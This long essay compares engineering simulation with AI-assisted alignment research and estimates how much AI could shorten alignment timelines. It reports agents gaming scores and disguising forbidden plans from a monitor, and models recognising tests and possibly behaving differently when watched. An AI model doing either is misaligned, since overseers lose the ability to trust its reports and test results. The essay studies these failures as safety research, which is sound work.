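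*HiLiftAeroML* (2026) provides training data for the same type of wing that the workshops use. Its simulations compute the large eddies and use a formula next to the surface, and the paper compares this method with experiments. To vary the positions of the slats and flaps freely, it replaces the brackets of the real wind-tunnel models with simplified ones. That makes sense for producing many examples, but the shapes in the dataset don't exactly match any that people have tested in a tunnel.

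Other researchers replace only one uncertain part of a simulation and leave the equations of motion in place. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) replaces the formula for the flow next to the surface. When the researchers tried it on the workshop's wing with slats and flaps, they concluded that other errors in the treatment of the flow near the surface probably dominated the result, which limited how much a better formula could help. *Numerical Simulation of Three-dimensional High-Lift Configurations Using Data-Driven Turbulence Model* (2025) tests a learned correction to a turbulence formula on the same family of wings, because these wings are more complicated than the earlier test cases and further from the training data.

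Both papers relied on existing measurements of a wing. Those in the second came from a pressurised wind tunnel at Farnborough in England. A computer can produce thousands more training examples overnight, which should bring a learned model closer to the simulation it imitates. But finding out how much that simulation differs from a real wing still takes time in the tunnel.

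## Whether the record applies to AI-assisted alignment research

Engineers needed wind tunnels, crash sleds and a purpose-built reactor to check how accurate their simulations were. An AI company's product is a program, so the company can run the product itself as often as it likes. This difference alone is a reason to doubt that the engineering record applies unchanged to alignment research.

Simulation can also be compared to two different things in alignment research. One is AI systems that might speed up researchers the way simulation sped up engineers, by trying far more ideas than people have time for. The other is the tests that a company runs on a new model before release, which are a kind of simulation because they are meant to predict what the model will do with real users. The record could be encouraging about AI as a research tool and discouraging about the tests, so each needs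 its own evidence.

### Ten failures with a score

The most detailed evidence on AI as a research tool comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study published in August 2026 by the fellowship programme of the AI company Anthropic. In it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models made by other companies and institutes.

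Five AI agents worked on each failure in parallel, starting from a literature survey that four other agents had prepared. Each agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how it performed. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code for shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents repeated this process until the scores stopped rising, for up to 48 hours. For most failures they tried between 150 and 220 methods.

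The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves: (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score). If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed 45/60, or 75%, of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores on them. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another gives √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. If a method brings no improvement on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. The researchers also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

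| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States a falsehood under pressure despite having the right answer | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
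| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

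In engineering terms, these figures are closer to calibration than to validation, because the agents kept adjusting their methods until the scores rose. The researchers therefore kept one more benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers also used Petri, a tool that stages adversarial conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models did better in almost every case. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

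For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities. Running five agents for 6.4 hours costs roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the cost of processors. Eight hours of one person's time costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour the researchers paid.

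This comparison favored the agents. The people submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents learned from every result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and that researchers at the leading AI companies might have produced better ideas.

A second experiment is harder to dismiss. The researchers started 30 runs from the human ideas and 30 from the agents' own, and the two groups did about equally well. So on problems like these, having a person choose the starting point made no measurable difference. The agents still depended on earlier human work, since 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed an approach published in 2023. Without the literature survey, the sycophancy score fell from about 29% to 21%, although that was a single run.

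The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor that read their written reasoning flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became the reported method for any failure, but the agents weren't trying very hard to hide what they did.

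The researchers also tried a setup closer to real use. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, the 65% is based on the Petri score, which Sonnet 5 was optimising, so it is weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere than the hidden benchmark results were. Nobody tested whether the improvement would persist after further training.

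An earlier Anthropic project, announced in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, had a similar outcome. The company's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the project's AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In both projects, someone had already defined the problem and supplied a way to score the answers, much as the IIHS did for carmakers with its corner-crash test.

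### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on questions that have no score to raise. The questions were the central ones in two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model trained on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an Opus 4.8 agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and a budget for processors. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

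The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the research was poor, and the original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

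The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The author Viet Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

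Each agent could send its draft to AI reviewers, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to change the experiment.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result isn't specific to one model. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

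Opus 4.8 succeeded in one study and failed in the other, so the difference must lie in the tasks and the standards. Beating one-off ideas on small models is easier than writing a NeurIPS paper. But it probably matters more that Chen's agents learned from a score, soon after each attempt, whether it had worked, whereas Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach. Tinoco could discard the flow calculations with odd pressure patterns because he had seen enough real wings, and the agents seem to have lacked that kind of judgement about research.

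So far AI agents resemble simulation in Thomke's data on car projects. They make each attempt much faster and cheaper, but how much that helps depends on whether people have organized the work to take advantage of fast attempts.

### What plays the part of the crash test

A crash test measures what a car does, regardless of what the simulation predicted. The equivalent for a language model is a record of its behavior with real users after release. OpenAI has started to forecast that behavior before release and compare the forecasts with the record.

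*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers take real conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. Another AI model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers grade the new model's real conversations the same way.

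They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures, much as Euro NCAP makes carmakers upload their simulations before the sled tests. Across 60 comparisons, the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types that OpenAI's older tests also cover, the method was right 92% of the time, while the older tests were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The older tests use prompts that researchers chose because they had caused trouble before.

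The correlation makes the method look better than it is, because a common misbehaviour usually stays common from one model to the next. The researchers had also planned to test the method against a forecast that every rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the method did not beat that forecast overall, but it did on 8 of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 erred in the unsafe direction. It was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from differences between the test system and the live product, which an engineer would call wrong boundary conditions.

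Two other weaknesses matter more for serious dangers. First, the same AI grader produces both the forecast and the measurement, so if it overlooks some kind of deception, the two will agree and both will be wrong. In a crash test, the dummy's sensors don't depend on the simulation. Second, a sample of conversations will usually miss rare events. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including even one case.

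The real measurement also comes only after release. That delay is acceptable for calculator hacking, which a company can correct in the next version. But a failure that does irreversible harm would be discovered too late, as the flaws in the Hartford roof were when it collapsed under snow.

### A test subject that can recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models can recognize tests. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. A model's score is roughly the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

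The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest. The most recent models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so if the trend has continued, current models would probably score higher.

The gap is wider between OpenAI's own tests and its real traffic. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

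A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise tests when asked, and they regard their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, provided it answers honestly. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on safety tests by strengthening or weakening the internal signals that correspond to test awareness. OpenAI used a monitor to detect written reasoning about how overseers would judge the model, and found it in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

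Carmakers also adapt to tests, and some strengthened only the side of the car that the IIHS tested. But the car body itself folds the same way whether or not anyone is measuring, while an AI model may behave differently in a test without anyone at the company having intended it. Euro NCAP's random choice of far-side tests keeps carmakers from knowing which tests to prepare for. That wouldn't help with a model that can recognise tests in general, because it could change its behaviour in whichever test was chosen.

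Building tests out of real conversations seems to help more. In OpenAI's simulated conversations, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use. This is harder for agents that edit files and send requests over a network, because researchers must also imitate everything the agent interacts with. When OpenAI used an AI model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools, another model classified the imitation as the real record only 11.6% of the time. Adding a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and other aids raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

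Automated research could make the problem worse. An agent that tries hundreds of methods against a test may find one that teaches the model to recognise the test and behave well only during it. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their work on the larger models by rejecting any method that increased test awareness, but this safeguard depends on how accurately they measured that awareness.

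### Why alignment could be harder, and why it could be easier

The engineers at Sleipner could have checked their program with the shear-force formula V = pL/2, because the laws of mechanics hold for every wall. No known equation gives the rate at which a language model will deceive people. Researchers can verify that a training program has no bugs, but they have no accepted theory for calculating how the trained model will behave in untested conditions. Reactor codes also relied on formulas fitted to experiments, but they combined them with undisputed conservation laws, whereas alignment researchers have to extrapolate from experimental fits alone.

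The models also change quickly. The four releases in OpenAI's study came out between August 2025 and March 2026. The NRC took more than 14 years to replace Appendix K, but the physics of boiling water stayed the same throughout. The weapons laboratories have managed without nuclear explosive tests partly by staying close to old designs, whereas AI companies keep moving away from theirs. Each new model is therefore a little like Boeing's first mostly composite wing, for which decades of experience with metal were only partly useful. Behaviour can also change without a new release. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation during the life of one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of it.

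In other respects alignment researchers have it much easier. LOFT's first nuclear test took more than a decade to prepare, while Chen's agents trained and scored hundreds of models within days. Alignment researchers can also experiment on the model that the company will release, whereas LOFT had to use a core half the normal height. Every copy of that model has the same weights, but BMW's hand-built prototypes only approximated the cars that left the factory.

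This advantage is smaller than it looks. The models in Chen's main experiments had about 2 to 7 billion adjustable numbers, which makes them scale models of a sort. The reactor downcomer tests showed that an error can reverse direction between a small rig and a full-size one. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is reassuring, but the leading commercial models are probably much larger still. The trial on an early version of Opus 4.8 is better evidence on this point.

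Some experiments will also stay slow or dangerous. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt would take days of serial time instead of half an hour. They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than the models' general abilities, for which feedback is easier to get. And a company can't run an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it would damage them. Software is much easier to copy than the world it acts in, so for the worst accidents AI researchers are in much the same position as reactor engineers.

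### Research that no experiment can settle

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can check it. Some of it tries to improve a number, as in Chen's study. Some resembles ordinary science, where experts must interpret the results but can always run another experiment. Both kinds can also draw on formal methods such as mathematical proof. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing. Examples are judging a plan for controlling systems that don't exist yet, or deciding which dangers a safety argument has to cover.

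He is fairly optimistic about automating the research that experiments can check, because people have a good record of evaluating science. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, where experts still disagree about basic questions. He therefore proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work. Automated researchers could, for example, test whether people judge difficult arguments better with AI help, or study how a model's behaviour on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't.

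One objection is that ordinary science is full of conceptual thinking. Suppose two laboratories measure how long a chemical signal lasts in the brain and get answers that differ by a factor of ten. Repeating the experiments will confirm both numbers, so somebody has to realise that one laboratory isn't measuring what its scientists think it is. Carlsmith replies that his distinction concerns how people check an idea, however much thought went into it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test it, so it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Similarly, if an AI system suggested that one laboratory had misinterpreted its measurement, scientists could probably test that with an experiment.

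His critics answer that this works only when the system identifies a problem. If it reports no important gaps in a paper, nobody can confirm that by experiment. Carlsmith thinks that, unless the system is deliberately holding back, companies will face the same difficulty when they automate any other science and will have strong commercial reasons to solve it. That seems too hopeful for safety work. The Hartford engineers' model had this kind of gap, the missing braces, and they didn't find it despite having strong commercial reasons to.

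*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that much alignment research consists of tasks where human approval doesn't show that the work is correct, so training AI systems on that approval won't make them reliable. It predicts that such systems will make more undetected systematic errors than human researchers do. The design firm that made the same mistake on Sleipner and Draugen shows how this could happen. If thousands of copies of one model do most of a field's research, they may share a blind spot, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

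The personas study suggests a difficulty that comes before any of this. Carlsmith is optimistic about research like this, where experiments can help answer the question, yet the agent still failed. However, both the AI reviewers and the human authors could tell that the paper was bad, as he would expect, and developers might be able to train better agents on such judgements. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers in their study were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

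Carlsmith largely accepts a further objection, that research on making models more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research. A company that automates capabilities research can eventually check the result against sales, and can try again if a model disappoints. Alignment researchers have no such final measure, and after some failures there may be no second attempt. He therefore thinks slowing capabilities research is extremely important, even if automated alignment research succeeds.

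## How far decades of alignment work could be compressed

Carlsmith's case for slowing capabilities research leaves open how long the slowdown should last. That depends on how much alignment research remains and how much of it AI can speed up. Nobody knows either number, but a short formula shows what someone must believe about them to think that a year, a decade or no delay would be enough.

### The arithmetic

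Suppose a body of research would take T years without AI. A share w of that time is waiting that the tool can't shorten, for example until a long experiment finishes. The tool does everything else k times as fast. The work then takes

T × (w + (1 − w)/k)

years. This is the formula Ball used for computers, with waiting in place of serial computation. The compression factor, the time without the tool divided by the time with it, is 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/k).

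If 30% of 25 years of work is waiting, the waiting takes 7.5 years. If AI does the other 17.5 years of work ten times as fast, that part takes 1.75 years and the total is 9.25 years, a compression factor of 2.7. However fast AI does that part, the total never falls below 7.5 years.

| Share of waiting (w) | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | No limit on k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.8 years | 4.8 years | 2.7 years | 2.5 years |
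| 30% | 16.3 years | 9.3 years | 7.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 50% | 18.8 years | 13.8 years | 12.6 years | 12.5 years |
| 80% | 22.5 years | 20.5 years | 20.1 years | 20 years |

Once k exceeds (1 − w)/w, about 2.3 when w is 30%, waiting takes up more than half of the compressed time. From the 9.25 years, doubling k from 10 to 20 saves less than a year, while halving w to 15% saves more than three.

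A good tool might also shorten the waiting. If the waiting becomes m times shorter, the total is T × (w/m + (1 − w)/k). With m at 3, the 9.25 years fall to 4.25. OpenAI's method of forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations is a small example, because it gives researchers an estimate before release that they would otherwise have to wait for. AI systems could also plan several long experiments to run side by side, provided that none depends on another's results. But m can also be less than 1 if harder failures take longer to appear, as Chen and colleagues expect. If the waiting doubled, the total would be 16.75 years even with k at 10.

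### Soares's serial years

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, argued that adding alignment researchers doesn't speed up the work the way adding ordinary workers does. In his simplified model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, this part would take 1,800 people ten years, because only a tenth of them would do the job correctly, and only half the time.

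The other 100 person-years fall into four pieces that take 25 years each. Four people can work on the pieces at once, but adding a fifth doesn't speed them up. The whole job therefore takes at least 25 years even with 1,000 researchers, although dividing 1,000 person-years evenly among them would give an estimate of one year.

Soares used the model to argue against researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that their work helps alignment even more. Suppose dangerous AI is 26 years away and alignment needs 25 years of serial work. Research that brings dangerous AI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too few even if the same research completes all 900 of the parallel person-years.

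Soares draws his evidence from the history of mathematics and physics. Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each seem to have needed one person to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Soares also thinks that fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas but not attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, a huge effort in the final five years won't be enough. He expects research on the behaviour of existing models to be much easier to divide among many people.

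Critics replied that Soares had picked the most serial kind of work, and that engineering is easier to split into parallel tasks, as rapid wartime progress suggests. Defenders of the model answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Both sides could be right about different parts of the field. Soares called the model a toy and offered the 25 years as an illustration, not an estimate.

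### Running the serial steps faster

Soares's model describes what happens when a field adds people, but AI systems could also do each step faster. One physicist who thought ten times as fast might have produced general relativity in a tenth of the time, which ten physicists working together could not have done. In the boldest forecasts, AI compresses decades of scientific and intellectual development into years or even months.

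In 2023 a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety work, put numbers on this argument. The researcher assumed that 100 tokens (short pieces of text) from a language model do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work, and that the model writes them in ten parallel streams of ten tokens each. At 50 tokens a second, each stream takes a fifth of a second, so the model works five times as fast as the person. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 times as much work per day.

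At that speed, one of Soares's 25-year pieces would take 20 months if it were all thinking, four years if 10% of it were waiting, and 8.7 years if 30% were. So the two sides mainly disagree about what fills the 25 years. Soares's examples are mostly hard thinking, which a faster thinker could shorten, whereas reactor engineers spent most of their years on LOFT building and running a machine.

Even the wait for a new generation might shrink, since a company can train a new model in months. But it would probably train that model on much the same literature, so the model might learn the same slightly wrong ideas.

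The factor of 15 depends on rough assumptions. The researcher admitted to more or less making up the figure of 100 tokens. If each stream had to write 100 tokens in sequence instead of ten, the speed-up would be only 1.5. People may also need to check the work, and they don't read any faster than before. If an AI system writes a proposal overnight and three experts need a month to decide whether it is sound, that month counts as waiting time.

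The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That figure is an overall compression factor, so it already includes any waiting. A factor of 2 implies that waiting made up at most half of the original time. But the finding is about making models more capable, and alignment research may gain less.

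A gap between the two would matter a lot. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of one group's research plan, considers when people could hand over safety work to AI systems. If that work needs conceptual research that is hard to check, and AI systems are comparatively bad at such research, they may already be speeding up capabilities research enormously by the time they are good enough to take over safety work. So k for alignment could become large only when very little time is left.

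### What the engineering cases suggest about waiting

The engineering record gives some idea of w, though only a rough one.

| Case | What counts as waiting | Share | Greatest possible compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling rules, 1974 to 1988 | About 11.5 of 14.7 years, until LOFT had run its nuclear tests | 80% | 1.3 |
| Corner crashes, 1993 to 2017 | 19 of 24 years, before the public ratings | 80% | 1.3 |
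| Wind tunnel work on Boeing's wings | The half of the testing that CFD did not replace | 50% | 2 |

These shares depend heavily on which dates and tasks one counts. The Boeing figure measures testing, not calendar time. The share could be even higher for whole airliners, judging by Boeing's original schedule for the 787.

The reactor figure is probably too high as an estimate of w, because engineers were already using codes during those years. If the codes made everything except the waiting three times as fast, the remaining 3.2 years of work would have taken about 9.5 without them, and waiting would have been 11.5 years out of 21, or 55%. The higher figure is still the right one for estimating how much a further tool could have helped.

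The corner-crash figure has a different weakness because it mostly measures how long companies neglected published evidence. An AI system that read every accident study might have pointed out the danger much sooner, but someone would still have had to act on the warning.

Alignment researchers can already run some experiments in half an hour, as Chen's agents did, so w could be well below 50% for failures that show up in small models. For failures that appear only in the most capable systems or after months of use, w could be as high as it was in the reactor case. The engineering cases suggest that a value near zero is optimistic for the field as a whole, but we can't use them to determine whether to expect 10% or 60%.

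### How much time people are asking for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains that a delay made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he would use the time for better-run operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

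An extra year or two for alignment makes the most sense if AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research. Suppose each has ten years of work left, of which 10% is waiting. If AI makes the rest 10 times faster for capabilities and 3 times faster for alignment, the capabilities work takes 1.9 years and the alignment work takes 4, so two extra years would nearly close the gap. This works only if little of the alignment work is waiting and not many years of it remain. Amodei claims only that the extra time would greatly reduce the risk, which is a lower standard than finishing the research.

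His concrete proposals would provide much less than a year of extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait as an experiment, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

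Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect of this with a forecasting model from his research group, the AI Futures Project. The 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14 days would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, and the training delay would add only two or three days. Lifland stresses that the main estimates are very uncertain, but they would have to be several times too low for the proposed waiting period to cause a year's delay.

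He thinks the world needs many years, even with AI helping on safety research. The group's plan, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), has the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the plan holds AI at the level of top human experts from 2030 and sets aside 2035 to 2039 for bringing alignment research to maturity. The cap makes AIs safer to use as researchers, but it also limits k.

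Others want longer. One commenter on the plan thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of AI chips could buy 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. People who ask for decades must either expect a lot of waiting or distrust AI-written alignment research so much that they would set k close to 1. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants AI companies to stop altogether. He compares them to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who can't see the edge and could go over it even at low speed. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the value of w or k.

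President Trump rejects a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* calls Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back (both quoted by the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). These objections are about who leads, not how long alignment research takes. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economics of *AI 2040* so implausible that he doubts its policy advice as well. That is a reason to distrust the plan, but it doesn't show that the research will be finished in time. Anyone who shares these objections, expects superintelligence around 2030 and wants alignment solved first has to assume that the research involves very little waiting.

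The table shows how little, for 25 years of remaining work. It counts from 2026 and takes 2030 as the date without a slowdown.

| Extra time | Years available | Most waiting that fits if k = 10 | If k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7% | 15% |
| 2 years | 6 | 16% | 23% |
| 10 years | 14 | 51% | 56% |
| 15 years | 19 | 73% | 76% |

The table is based on the optimistic assumption that AI works at full speed from the start. If k stayed at 2, even the ten-year delay would allow only 12% waiting.

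The 25-year figure could also be badly wrong. If only ten years of work remained, it would fit into four years with k at 10, even if a third of it were waiting. If 50 years remained, the ten-year delay would be enough only if waiting made up no more than a fifth of the work.
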